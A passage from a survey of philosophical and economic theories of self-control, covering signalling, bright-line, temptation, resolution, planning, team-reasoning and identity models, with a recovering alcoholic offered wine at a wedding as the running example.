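If a locked cabinet would keep anyone sober, a sober evening is no evidence of willpower, so the woman's confidence that she is strong-willed stays at 70%. A heavy fine has nearly the same effect. If strong-willed people never drank when facing the fine and weak-willed people drank 5% of the time, refusing a drink would raise her confidence only to 71%.

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that outside control on the first evening never makes a person more likely to try on the second, and sometimes makes her less likely to. Very confident people try either way. People with very little confidence benefit overall, because they stay sober while the control lasts. Control harms those in between, who might otherwise have built a record of their own. The woman who starts at 20% is still at 20% when the control ends, so she doesn't try, and she now wants more control.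 If she expects to be under control later, she also has less reason to protect her reputation now.

Their example is a child with strict parents. Applied to disulfiram, the argument implies that six sober months on the drug give a patient little confidence that she will stay sober in the seventh, after she stops taking it. That holds only if she attributes her sobriety entirely to the tablets. If she chose to take one every morning, she has also learned something about herself. The model leaves out the possibility that cravings fade during abstinence, whatever the reason for abstaining, which would count in favour of outside control.

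### Excuses and rigid rules

Some evenings are harder than others. A woman who drinks on the day of a funeral may be weak-willed, or she may have faced a craving that would have defeated almost anyone. In a second version of the model, the cost of the craving varies, and she may later be unable to tell whether a lapse had a good excuse. Strong-willed people hold out on ordinary evenings and weak-willed people give in on hard ones. That leaves four possible patterns:

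| Pattern | Strong-willed, hard evening | Weak-willed, ordinary evening |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | Gives in | Gives in |
| Flexible | Gives in | Holds out |
| Bright-line | Holds out | Holds out |
| Compulsive | Holds out | Gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, because it allows exceptions only when they are justified. It can work for a confident person who can reliably tell a real excuse from an invented one. But a weak-willed woman who can't tell them apart could drink on an ordinary evening and later tell herself it had been a hard one, and the rule would fail. The strict rules that remain make the strong-willed hold out when they need not, let the weak-willed give in when they should not, or do both.

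A strong-willed person may then hold out on a hard evening only because she fears looking weak to herself. Bénabou and Tirole call this compulsive when the cost of holding out exceeds the benefit even when judged calmly, and they give misers, workaholics and anorexics as examples. Compulsive behavior is most likely among people with little confidence in their willpower. Confident people can also become compulsive if they treat every lapse as proof of weakness, but a more forgiving pattern is also possible for them.

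Experiments by Kivetz and Simonson have been cited as evidence that people can follow their own rules too strictly. About a quarter of participants preferred a treat, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, to a cash prize worth as much or more. Some explained that they would only have spent the cash on something like rent. When the alternative was credit towards groceries, 92% took the cash.

Never drinking isn't necessarily compulsive in this sense. If a relapse would ruin the woman's life, she is better off refusing a drink even on the day of the funeral. The rule is excessive only for someone who could have had the drink safely.

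### Reputation between day and night

In a model by the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), a "day" self makes commitments and a "night" self can keep or break them. According to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, the two selves play a repeated game, and the night self keeps the commitments to build a reputation. The journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* has accepted de Font-Reaulx's paper on the subject, *Do Expected Utility Maximizers Have Commitment Issues?*

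Suppose that in such a repeated game, the night self gains 10 by breaking tonight's commitment, but the day self will then never trust it again. If that trust is worth 2 to the night self on every later night, and each night counts for 90% as much as the one before, the night self loses 18 in future value by breaking the commitment, so it does better to keep it.

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* objects that the model keeps the day and night selves as the same players in every round, although each round is meant to be a different day. If tonight's self is a new player who is gone by morning, the loss of 18 falls on its successors, and it will take the 10 unless it cares about them. If the model assumes that it does care, it assumes some of the unity over time that it was meant to explain.

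Bénabou and Tirole's model doesn't have this problem. Each time-slice is a separate player, but it cares, at a discount, about what happens the next evening. Bénabou and Tirole also avoid repeated games in which the person knows her own willpower, because such games have infinitely many equilibria and the threats in them may not be credible. After a broken promise, the day self might well do better to forgive and start again. In their own model, a lapse changes what the woman believes about herself, and she can't restore her confidence just by agreeing to overlook it.

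### Why abstinence can hold where moderation fails

The need to rule out excuses is one argument for a bright line. Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, gives another, in which nobody is uncertain about her willpower. The consumer in this model is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter who knows that she is one. She carries a stock of past consumption from one day to the next:

tomorrow's stock = ρ × today's stock + today's consumption

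Here ρ is the share of the stock that remains after a day. A larger stock makes her worse off but also increases her desire for the next drink. Each day's self decides how much to drink given the current stock and what later selves will do.

A bright line in this model is a level of stock that she can maintain. If her stock is just below the line, it drifts back up to it, but if it is just above, she drinks more and more until she settles into heavy use. Dong proved that if the consumer cares enough about the long run, every equilibrium without a bright line ends in excessive consumption. In those equilibria, later selves eventually make up for a small excess, so tonight's self has little reason to avoid one. With a bright line, a small excess leads to lasting heavy use, and the fear of that keeps her from crossing it. Under some further conditions, such a line makes some of her selves better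 off and none worse off, at least when her stock starts near or above it.

The line can be at moderate drinking, but then it is fragile. Suppose 30% of the stock remains each day and the line is at a stock of 1, which she maintains by drinking 0.7 a day. One evening she goes over, to 1.2. The next day she could get back to 1 by drinking 0.64 instead of 0.7. If she would rather do that than binge, she knows that a small excess does no harm, so the line doesn't restrain her. But if she would rather binge even when she is at the line, she won't stay there. The line can therefore hold only if she is indifferent between staying at it and bingeing, and then any unexpected increase in her craving leads her to binge.

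Total abstinence does not need this balance. After one drink, her stock is 1, then 0.3, then 0.09, and it never returns to zero. Since no later self can undo the first drink, she doesn't have to be indifferent for the threat of a relapse to be credible. She can clearly prefer abstinence to heavy drinking, and a small unexpected craving won't change that. Such an equilibrium exists when her bias towards the present is neither very strong nor very weak, and when the substance is so harmful that a consistent person who cared as much about the long run would avoid it.

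Dong suggests that this may be why over 90% of addiction treatment programmes in the United States are based on abstinence. The programmes could have other reasons, so the figure is only weak support for the model. The model also fits a recovering alcoholic awkwardly. Her stock never returns exactly to zero, and in the equilibrium with a line at abstinence, anyone even slightly above zero goes back to heavy drinking. If six years without a drink effectively count as zero, a lapse can also be undone, though slowly. In the model, heavy past use always leads to more heavy use, so it cannot explain how she stopped unless she had outside help, such as a stay in a residential clinic.

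The model also requires her to foresee her own future behaviour. In an example with a simple utility function, Dong shows that a naive consumer, who expects to behave consistently from tomorrow on, never adopts a bright line. Many of the people Ainslie asked saw no link between backsliding today and resisting tomorrow, so such foresight may be uncommon.

### Temptation without conflicting selves

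All these models set a person's time-slices against one another. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, give her a single, consistent preference instead, but let it depend on the options she has as well as on what she chooses. Each option has a commitment utility *u*, which is its value when nothing else is available, and a temptation utility *v*. The value of a set of options is

max(u + v) − max(v)

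She picks the option with the highest total of *u* and *v*. Self-control reduces her utility by the difference between the *v* of the most tempting option and the *v* of the one she picks.

Suppose a sober evening at the wedding has a *u* of 100 and a *v* of zero, while drinking has a *u* of 40 and a *v* of 50. Sobriety has the higher total, 100 against 90, so she refuses the wine. But resisting the temptation takes 50 off the evening's value, leaving it worth only 50 to her. If a quiet evening at home with no alcohol in the house is worth 80, she will stay at home, even though she knows she would have refused the wine. This is the clearest difference in behaviour between the two approaches, since the sophisticated chooser in the first version of the wedding stayed at home only because she expected to drink. *Temptation*, a survey by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), treats the wish to remove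 temptations from one's future options as the common theme of the models it covers.

To represent addiction, Gul and Pesendorfer multiply *v* by a number that rises with the amount consumed in the previous period. In the example, if a glass of wine raises that number by more than a fifth, the total for drinking goes above 100 and she drinks again the next time. One lapse then causes another without affecting her confidence or her view of herself. An observer who saw only the two lapses could not tell whether this process or a loss of confidence caused the second.

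Gul and Pesendorfer defend the single preference with a story about a smoker who throws out his last pack and then visits a friend, who offers him a cigarette. When reproached, the friend replies that only yesterday's self wanted to quit, and that today's self came to visit. Most people would think this a poor excuse. Gul and Pesendorfer's view that the offer simply makes the smoker worse off matches how people ordinarily talk about temptation. But someone who believes in conflicting selves can also side with the self who wanted to quit, so the story doesn't settle how the mind works.

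Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that a tax on drugs harms users, because it makes giving in more expensive without removing the temptation. Their account implies that smokers should vote against cigarette taxes, whereas a well-known model with conflicting selves implies that smokers should want them. In a 2002 poll about a proposed 61-cent increase in Connecticut's cigarette tax, 66% of smokers opposed it and 32% supported it. Gul and Pesendorfer concede that the supporters may have been thinking of the state's budget deficit, and that the opponents may simply have disliked paying more.

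In this account, the woman refuses because sobriety is worth the effort of resisting. The account is less able to explain why the effort varies. If she finds it easy to refuse after six years, the model can represent that as a low *v*, but it doesn't explain what lowered it. Ainslie complains that economists' recent models of self-control leave out how motives interact while the temptation is present, and that seems fair here.

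Gul and Pesendorfer's original model also assumes that a person sees her goals clearly when she decides whether to bind herself. Noor's *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (2010) drops this assumption and lets temptation affect the choice between sets of options too, so she may feel drawn to keep a tempting option open. Kopylov and Noor's *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (2016) adds doubts about the goal itself. Its example is a compulsive gambler who would rather see a film than gamble, but goes to the casino because he tells himself that a little gambling is fine or that he can easily resist. Once there, he gambles as usual. The original model rules this out, because someone who is certain to give in gains nothing from having the option.

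An alcoholic on disulfiram can fail in the same way. She decides in the evening to take her tablet the next morning, but then she wonders whether she has to give up drinking altogether and doesn't take it. Kopylov and Noor call this weak resolve, and show that people who expect such doubts may have reason to stop all at once instead of cutting down.

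## Resolutions and plans: not reopening the question

A patient decides one night to give up drinking altogether. The next day she starts to wonder whether she must, so she skips her disulfiram. She has reopened a question she had settled. Several philosophers think people keep commitments largely by leaving such questions closed. On this view, a woman who refuses wine at a wedding is acting on her earlier decision not to drink. She need not work out what a glass would lead to or ask what kind of person she is.

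### Resolutions against expected temptation

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later. Someone who plans to eat at one restaurant and then prefers another is at worst fickle. But someone who resolves to stop drinking and then takes a glass because she wants one is weak-willed, since she made the resolution to withstand that desire. Holton doesn't count every broken resolution as weakness, though. Someone who resolves out of curiosity to go without water for two days, and is desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to carry on.

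When the tray comes, the woman can revise her resolution (change it) or reconsider it (suspend it while she thinks the matter through again). She can also rehearse it, reminding herself of it and perhaps of her reasons, without suspending it. Holton holds that willpower is mostly the effort of refusing to reconsider. Reconsidering is risky because a craving can distort her judgement, so that she sincerely concludes that one glass would be fine. He compares reconsidering to taking the bolts out of a sluice just to feel the force of the water.

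She can't keep the wine out of her thoughts altogether. Trying to suppress a thought tends to bring it back, and she has to notice a glass to refuse it. But reconsidering takes several steps, and Holton thinks people can usually stop partway. If someone asks you not to think of the number two, you will almost certainly fail, but you can easily comply with a request not to do a long multiplication. Similarly, she may be unable to help thinking about a drink, but she can stop before working out whether weddings should be an exception.

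In Ainslie's bargain, by contrast, she weighs the wine against her later sobriety and finds sobriety worth more. Holton accepts that her beliefs about later evenings matter, since she is unlikely to make an effort tonight if she is sure she will give in next week. But those beliefs only have to motivate her to use her willpower, not outweigh the wine.

Some of Holton's evidence comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which a child could ring a bell and get one cookie, or wait for an adult and get two. Children who could see the cookies were much worse at waiting, even if they saw the two they would get by waiting. Many of the children who held out distracted themselves, and now and then quietly reminded themselves what they were waiting for. Holton infers that seeing a reward provokes reconsideration. The results fit equally well with what Ainslie calls suppression, since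 a child who covers her eyes keeps the temptation out of mind.

Holton also points out that recovering alcoholics relapse more often when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and that these states undermine all of a person's resolutions at once. He concludes that they weaken a general capacity, though they could instead make every temptation stronger. He also relied on experiments in which people who had just exercised self-control did worse on a second task, but most large replications have since failed to find that effect.

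In Holton's later version of the theory, a resolution consists of two intentions, one not to drink and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), objects that temptation can corrupt the second as easily as the first. If a craving can lead the woman to think that one glass is fine, it can also lead her to think that there is no harm in reconsidering. Holton partly answers this in his earlier paper, where he says that not reconsidering has to be an ingrained habit, because someone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun to. But then the habit explains her refusal, and the resolution explains only how she acquired the habit.

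*How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler 2024) describes a temptation that involves no reconsidering. Someone who has decided not to drink on weekday evenings tells himself that a small glass of wine isn't really drinking. He breaks his decision without taking it back, because it left some doubt about what would count as breaking it. A resolution never to drink leaves less room for this than a resolution to drink less, which may be another reason abstinence is easier to keep than moderation. But the woman could still tell herself that a sip for the toast doesn't count.

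### Whether it is rational to leave the question closed

A habit of not reconsidering could work well and still be irrational. Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who ought to give up soon, though this morning's cigarette will hardly harm her. She has no reason to skip it if she has resolved to stop next week, but it seems that she should skip it if she has resolved to stop today. Only the resolution makes the difference. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and many find it unacceptable because it would let people create a reason to do anything just by deciding to do it.

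Holton answers that the resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, rather than a reason to refuse the cigarette. She leaves the question closed because people who do so tend to achieve more of their long-term goals. Once she reopens it, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and the others may well outweigh it.

In lecture notes from 2009, Holton argues that it is irrational to reconsider, conclude that you should change course, and then carry on as before, but not to leave alone a resolution that you would change if you reconsidered it. His example is someone defending a ship against an attacker somewhere within a 30-degree arc. By waiting and calculating, she could find the exact position and fire a single missile, but she expects further attacks that will need her attention. She therefore decides to fire a barrage across the whole arc when the time comes, and doesn't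 reconsider. She does this to save time. The woman at the wedding has plenty of time, but she avoids reconsidering because she can't trust what she would conclude.

### Plans and later regret

Bratman's theory starts from ordinary planning. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), he describes how people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in gradually, and carry them out when the time comes. Plans help people coordinate with others and with their own later activities, but only if they are fairly stable. Since people have limited time and attention, Bratman thinks they do best if they usually don't reconsider their plans.

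Bratman also discusses someone who does reconsider, such as a diner who has a one-glass rule for wine and is deciding whether to have a second. The diner still prefers a pattern of one-glass dinners to a pattern of two-glass dinners, but would rather have the second glass just this once. Bratman accepts that a present preference normally overrides an earlier plan, and thinks that denying this would amount to worshipping one's policies, but he offers two grounds for an exception.

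One argument is that the rule better represents where the diner stands, because it organises his thought and action over a long stretch of his life, while his wish for a second glass concerns only this evening. Taken alone, this argument would also protect bad policies. If a man has drunk every evening for twenty years and one night would rather not, it would favour his policy of drinking over his wish to abstain, because the policy has long organised his life.

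The other ground, regret, does exclude the drinker's policy. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) states Bratman's no-regret condition in two parts. When you form an intention, you must expect not to regret following through, and you must expect to regret it if you don't. The woman at the wedding meets both parts, since she expects to be glad tomorrow if she refuses and sorry if she drinks. The man who has drunk for twenty years fails the second part, since he doesn't expect to regret a night off.

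Bratman argues that a person who plans her life normally identifies with how she will see things later, so knowing that she will regret a choice undermines the authority of her present preference for it. If regret were instead just another bad consequence, like a hangover, the woman could add it to the others, and expected utility would explain her refusal once avoiding it was worth more than 10 to her at the tray. Bratman's argument gives no reason to refuse to someone who doesn't care how she will see things tomorrow.

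### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka (1983) devised a case that separates the benefits of intending to do something from the benefits of doing it. An eccentric billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you quite ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. A reliable device detects your intention, and the money reaches your account in the morning, whether or not you later drink the toxin. You may not make a side bet or arrange for a machine to administer the toxin. By noon you will already have the money, so you will have no reason to drink. But if you can foresee this at midnight, it seems you can't form the intention, so you don't get the million.

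Bratman's condition explains why. The intention to drink the toxin fails both parts of the condition, because you expect to regret drinking it and not to regret leaving it undrunk. The resolution to stay sober meets both.

Hinchman argues that a variant of the toxin case passes Bratman's test when it should fail. Suppose you have an important lecture to give tomorrow afternoon and have just thought of a serious objection to your argument. You need the whole morning to deal with it, and reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would be worse for you than the illness, which won't start until the evening. You expect to be glad if you drink without reconsidering and sorry if you reconsider, so both parts of Bratman's condition hold. Hinchman thinks you still can't intend to drink, because all the benefits come from the intention and none from drinking. He had earlier judged this case the other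 way, so intuitions about it may not be very secure.

He proposes that an intention is an invitation to your later self to trust you. You follow through by acting without rechecking the reasoning, though you would stop if you saw signs that your earlier self was unreliable. You can form the intention only if you don't expect to regret that trust. If you drank the toxin, you would later wonder why you had listened to yourself. The woman at the tray may also briefly feel that her decision was foolish, but that feeling comes from a passing change in her preferences, and she can expect it to be gone by morning. The later self is the one who trusts, so a history of broken resolutions doesn't show that a woman is wrong to make another, though it gives her reason to doubt that she will keep it.

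McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier defend keeping to a plan even after thinking again, on the grounds that resolute people gain by it, as the wedding example shows. Five days ahead, the woman counted missing her friend's wedding as a loss of 2, which on the same curve is a loss of 12 on the evening itself. By the standards she would have at the tray, a sophisticated chooser who stays at home has an evening worth 38, while a resolute chooser has one worth 50. Going and refusing was also the plan she ranked best five days ahead, so being resolute beats precommitting from either point of view. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, infers that if resoluteness is rational, accepting a loss to bind oneself may be needlessly roundabout. But once the woman is at the wedding, she can no longer choose to be at home, and taking the wine would give her 60 rather than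 the 50 she gets by refusing.

Gauthier replies that she should judge the plan as a whole, by whether carrying it out leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it, even if she could now do better still by dropping it. Someone who drinks the toxin is ill but a million dollars richer, so she should drink, and can therefore intend to. Kavka had aimed the puzzle at Gauthier's views, and according to Hinchman most of the literature has sided with Kavka. Another difficulty is that the test's result depends on what the person would have done without the plan. In the wedding example, the woman's plan passes if she would otherwise have stayed at home, but by her standards at the tray it fails if she would otherwise have gone to the wedding and drunk.

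Holton thinks you have reason to reconsider drinking the toxin, since the money has arrived and the intention no longer serves a purpose. But you also have reason not to reconsider, since the resolution was meant to resist your desire to avoid the illness. If you do reconsider, he thinks you shouldn't drink. He adds that if people could get the necessities of life only by forming such intentions, parents would teach their children not to reconsider them, and such habits would seem perfectly rational.

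*Resolutions and Rational Bootstrapping*, a 2009 blog post, suggests that a person might win the prize by using Ainslie's personal rules. The post points out that the billionaire forbids outside incentives, so you would need some internal way to create a reason to drink. Someone who had staked her confidence in all her resolutions on keeping this one would have such a reason at noon. The woman at the tray has something at stake even without doing this, because the benefits of staying sober still lie ahead of her. So one can think both that she should refuse the wine and that nobody should drink the toxin.

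### Sartre's gambler

In *Being and Nothingness*, Jean-Paul Sartre describes a gambler who fears ruin and resolves to stop. The next day, at the gaming table, he finds that the resolution no longer restrains him. The barrier he thought he had put between himself and gambling is now "no more than a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling", and he sits down to play. Sartre took such moments to show that people are not bound by their past decisions and have to make them again each time. If so, the woman's old resolution can't explain why she refuses a drink today, because she must be choosing sobriety afresh.

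Holton could say that the gambler went wrong when he checked whether his resolution still bound him, because checking reopened the question. That explains how he came to play, but not why he was wrong to play, since Holton thinks a resolution carries little weight once someone has reconsidered it. Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions* argues that the general benefits of planning don't explain why he was wrong either, because one evening's gambling won't destroy his ability to pursue his goals as long as he returns to his plans afterwards.

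Sun proposes that a resolution creates a reason in the way a promise does. If you promise to collect a friend from the airport, she can plan her day around it. If you resolve to watch only one episode of a series tonight, you can likewise count on writing afterwards. The gambler's mistake is to overlook a reason he gave himself yesterday. Sun thinks bootstrapping is no threat, because nobody considers it a problem for promises. A promise to meet a flight lapses if the airline cancels the flight, and a resolution can lapse in the same way. If you resolve to watch television when you ought to be working, you gain a reason to watch, but it is too weak to make watching rational. Bales and Handfield (2021) also hold that resolutions provide reasons.

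A good resolution must then give a much stronger reason than a bad one. Sun explains the difference with Bratman's idea that some commitments represent a person's own point of view. But that idea was already a reason to favour sobriety over a passing wish for wine, so it is unclear how much the comparison with promises adds. Another familiar problem with promises to oneself is that the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so the gambler could apparently release himself at the table.

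*Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) sketches a reply that doesn't require the resolution to have any force of its own. The gambler disagrees with the person he was yesterday, and this may give him reason to distrust his present judgement, as disagreement with a well-informed colleague might. He was probably the better judge yesterday, when he was away from the table. However, he might accept that he ought to stop and still play.

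### The person as a team

Team reasoning, a theory that economists and philosophers developed for groups, suggests another way to resist. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who each ask "What should I do?" will both defect. If they ask "What should we do?", they can look for the best combination of actions and each do their part. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013) treats a person at different times as the members of such a team. The woman at the tray may take the wine if she asks what she should do now, but she can resist by asking what she should do as a person over time.

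Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, works through the example of Jo, who has an exam in two days and will pass only if she studies on both. Studying costs her 3 each day, and passing is worth 10. If each day's Jo cares only about that day, she will rest. For the team, studying on both days is worth 4 in total, resting on both is worth 0, and studying on the first day only is worth −3. If *p* is the chance that tomorrow's Jo will also reason as a member of the team, today's Jo should study if

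4p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means that *p* must be more than 3/7, or about 43%.

Expectations therefore play a different role here than in Ainslie's bargain. In his account, the woman has no reason to refuse if she is sure to stay sober anyway. In Gold's example, Jo's reason to study is strongest when she is certain that her later self will do her part, even if nothing Jo does today affects whether she will.

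Gold also allows that the best plan for the team might include an occasional lapse. The best plan for the woman at the wedding would include none if the team adds up her evenings without discounting them, because each sober evening is then worth 100 and each evening of drinking only 60. But someone who values all her evenings equally would refuse the wine even if she didn't think of herself as a team. Gold concedes a similar point about Jo, which is partly why Gold uses an exam that requires both days of study.

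Gold thinks that Holton's resolutions need team reasoning to work. If the woman thinks only about this evening, she has a good reason to ignore her resolution, because she knows she made it to stop herself doing what she now wants. The resolution can help by reminding her that she has interests beyond tonight. She can then reconsider it safely, because reasoning as a person who exists over time will lead her to the same answer. Holton's account offers her less help once she starts to reconsider.

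It is less clear what leads someone to think this way. Gold suggests that temptation draws attention to the conflict between present and later interests, making people less likely to identify with themselves over time. She adds that people with borderline personality disorder often have both an unstable sense of self and poor impulse control, which her theory could connect. But they also tend to have intense moods and difficulty controlling their attention, and either might make them impulsive. Gold also does not claim that a woman who thinks only about tonight is reasoning badly about how to get what she wants.

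### What passes through her mind

Under each of these accounts, the woman might have a different thought when the waiter holds out the tray, and a fellow guest who wanted her to drink would need a different approach.

| Account | What she may think | What might weaken her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Holton | "I've given up", or nothing at all | Any question that makes her think it through again |
| Bratman | "I'd be sorry tomorrow" | Convincing her that she wouldn't be |
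| Hinchman | Nothing, or "I had my reasons" | Evidence that she made the decision in a panic |
| McClennen and Gauthier | "I came here on the understanding that I wouldn't" | Evidence that the plan has left her worse off |
| Sun | "I told myself I wouldn't" | A change of circumstances that cancels the resolution |
| Gold | "What should I do, given my whole life?" | Keeping her mind on this one evening |

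A friend who reminded the woman of the long-term benefits of sobriety could also weaken her resolve, although Gold's theory implies that the reminder should strengthen it. Holton cites research in which people who thought about the rewards of resisting gave in more often when those rewards were about as large as the temptation, but became firmer when the rewards were much larger. At the tray, she values sobriety at 50 and the wine at 60, so on that evidence her friend would do better to change the subject.

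Even after six years, the woman seems likely to need a brief reminder such as "I don't drink", because she still feels quite a strong urge to drink. In this she is probably unlike Holton's runner, who forces himself out of bed at six every morning until he does it automatically and no longer needs willpower. Her words could remind her of a decision, which she could withdraw on the spot, or describe her character, which she could hardly change in one evening.

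## Identity as something valued and identity as a limit on choice

A woman who tells a waiter "I don't drink" may be describing her character, which could lead her to refuse wine in several ways. She may dislike acting out of character, much as she dislikes a headache. She may want to go on believing that she is a sober person. Her character may rule drinking out, so that she never compares the wine with anything else. Or taking the glass may make no sense to her as the next event in her life. In each case she acts on a self-model, her picture of what kind of agent she is. But an expected utility maximiser could have either of the first two motives, so identity is a rival explanation only if her character affects her choice in some way other than by lowering the utility of drinking.

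### Identity as a payoff

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's sense of self to the economist's utility function:

U = U(a, a′, I)

Here *a* stands for her own actions, *a′* for other people's actions, and *I* for her identity, or self-image. Her identity depends on several things in turn:

I = I(a, a′; c, e, P)

The categories *c* are the social groups in which she places herself and others, and *e* stands for her given characteristics. The prescriptions *P* are norms for how people in each category should behave and what they should ideally be like. If the woman at the wedding thinks of herself as a recovering alcoholic, and thinks that recovering alcoholics don't drink, drinking a glass of wine damages her self-image and lowers her utility, even if nobody finds out.

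Akerlof and Kranton illustrate this with people who think of themselves as "Greens" and believe that Greens should do Activity One. Some of them would enjoy Activity Two more, by V, but a Green who does it loses I_s in self-image. If nobody else reacts, a Green who prefers Activity Two keeps to Activity One only when I_s is greater than V. At the wedding, V is 10, because the woman values the wine at 60 and staying sober at 50. If she loses 15 in self-image by drinking, the wine is worth only 45 to her and she refuses it.

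Other Greens may also feel threatened when someone breaks the rule, and punish her for it. Suppose the woman would lose only 6 in self-image by drinking, less than the 10 she would gain. She would drink if she were alone. If she had brought a friend from Alcoholics Anonymous whose reproach would take away another 8, she would refuse, since her total loss of 14 would be more than 10. But the friend's reproach is outside enforcement, and she came alone, so she will refuse only if the loss in self-image is more than 10 by itself.

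Akerlof and Kranton cite experiments at the University of Michigan as evidence that people care about their self-image for its own sake. An accomplice bumped into male students in a hallway and insulted them. Insulted Southerners responded more aggressively than insulted Northerners in a word-completion test and worried more often that the experimenter thought them unmanly. Akerlof and Kranton argue that the students must have been concerned about their own sense of self, because they would probably never meet the experimenter again. But the students were still worrying about what another person thought, whereas nobody at the woman's table would think anything of her taking a glass.

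If the loss of self-image comes at the moment of drinking, she carries out her plan because she prefers sobriety throughout. Five days ahead, she values sobriety at 14.3 and the drink at 7.5, and at the tray she values them at 50 and 45. But if she would feel the loss only the next morning, it counts for just 7.5 at the tray. The wine is then worth 52.5 to her, more than the 50 for sobriety, so she drinks.

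Any refusal fits this model if I_s is large enough, so the model explains little without independent evidence of how large I_s is. One approach is to look for things that change I_s. Akerlof and Kranton suggest that a campaign could raise it by making an activity more loathsome to the people in a category. If fewer of them then do the activity, while its price and its effects on their health stay the same, identity is a reasonable explanation.

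### Identity as a belief worth protecting

A woman's self-image may also suffer because drinking changes what she believes about herself. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2004 model, her confidence in her willpower matters because she won't try to stay sober without it. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, propose that good or bad news about oneself is also pleasant or painful straight away, whatever it leads to. They split the utility of an act *x* into two parts:

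total utility = u(x, θ) + λ × [expected V(θ) after choosing x − expected V(θ) before]

The disposition θ might be her inclination to drink. V(θ) is how she would feel if she found out for certain how strong it was, and λ is how much such news matters to her. Outcome utility, u(x, θ), comes from what the act brings about. The rest is diagnostic utility, which comes from what the act reveals. *A Response to Prelec* gives the example of a former smoker who considers having just one cigarette. Smoking it would have positive outcome utility and negative diagnostic utility. Even a small act can be revealing. Prelec and Bodner point out that if you take a dollar from a collection plate when nobody is looking, you are as much a thief as if you had taken the whole plate.

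Prelec and Bodner assume that the woman's "gut" knows her disposition and influences her actions, but that she can consciously learn her disposition only by observing those actions. They argue that she may still be unsure of it after six years of sobriety because people often ignore a long record and give too much weight to their latest performance, as a lecturer might after a bad lecture.

People seem to look for good news about themselves even when they can't change the facts. In the cold-water experiment that Holton discusses, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky told half the participants that people with bad hearts tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the other half that they tolerate it worse. After exercising, the vast majority kept their hands in the water for longer or shorter than before, whichever suggested a healthy heart. Most didn't realize they had tried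 to influence the result.

Prelec and Bodner apply the model to two men, Tom and Harry, who each have the chance of a casual sexual encounter. The temptation each man feels is the sum of a permanent inclination and the pull of the moment. Both are numbers between zero and one, with all values equally likely, and neither man knows how much of his temptation comes from which. Tom doesn't want to be the kind of person who enjoys such encounters. Harry doesn't mind what kind of person he is, but would like to believe that he won't have many more such encounters.

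Suppose the disutility of an encounter is two-thirds for each man, measured on the same scale as the temptation, and λ is 1. If they didn't care what their choices revealed, they would give in whenever the temptation exceeded two-thirds, which is 78% of the time. Because they do care, they give in only when it exceeds 1, which is half the time. At that threshold, Tom estimates his inclination at two-thirds if he gives in and one-third if he abstains. Harry's estimates of how often he will give in later happen to be the same two numbers. An observer could not tell that Tom refuses because of his identity and Harry because of his forecast.

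Their motives differ more when lapses are rare. Suppose both men lapse only 2% of the time. If Tom lapses, he learns that his inclination is close to the maximum, about 0.93 rather than 0.49. Harry learns only that he will probably lapse 13% of the time rather than 2%. The lapse therefore hurts Tom nearly four times as much. A woman six years sober is presumably also unlikely to lapse, so if dread of what a drink would reveal is enough to stop her, her dread is more likely to be like Tom's.

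The angel in Monterosso's problem separates the two motives. If an angel promises the woman that she will never drink again after tonight, whatever she does now, then drinking a glass tonight gives her no evidence about her future drinking. Harry's reason to refuse disappears, but Tom's remains, because he would still find out what he is like. Ainslie's lecture audiences saw no reason for the smoker to refuse, so they apparently didn't attribute Tom's motive to her. But she was still trying to quit, so smoking a cigarette would hardly have surprised her. Asking about someone six years sober would be a better test.

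If the woman knows that she refuses partly to think well of herself, she has to give herself less credit for refusing. Prelec and Bodner show that her opinion of herself then does not improve on average, but that she keeps refusing because a lapse would lower it. They expect such people to gradually adopt rules containing "always" or "never". If she is unaware of the motive, she gives herself full credit for each refusal and ends up thinking too well of herself.

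Prelec and Bodner describe diagnostic utility as "just another source of pleasure", which a person balances against the others. Both Tom and Harry therefore maximise expected utility. Prelec and Bodner also concede that their model leaves out struggle. In it, a person with a strong diagnostic motive does the right thing without strain. The woman at the wedding refuses despite quite a strong urge, so the model may predict her choice without describing her struggle.

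In *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (2011), Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs about one's own values as an asset. Over the years a person builds up something such as a marriage, a faith or a sober life. The more she believes she cares about it, the more she looks forward to enjoying it, and she judges how much she cares partly from what she has done. Suppose that drinking would lower the woman's confidence that sobriety matters to her from 90% to 60%, and that she values this confidence in proportion to the sober life she has built. If that life is worth 20 to her, she would lose 6 by drinking, and she drinks. If it is worth 50, she would lose 15, and she refuses.

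People with more to lose will give up more to protect their belief about who they are, and each sacrifice can add to what they have to lose. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people can therefore keep investing more in an identity without becoming better off. People who are unsure of their identity also have more reason to prove it than those who are certain of it.

Bénabou and Tirole use the same model to explain taboos on even thinking about certain trades. A woman who asks herself how much money she would take to break her sobriety may get the unwelcome news that some amount would be enough, so she may do better not to ask. She could therefore be maximising expected utility even if she never weighs the wine against anything.

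### Identity as a limit

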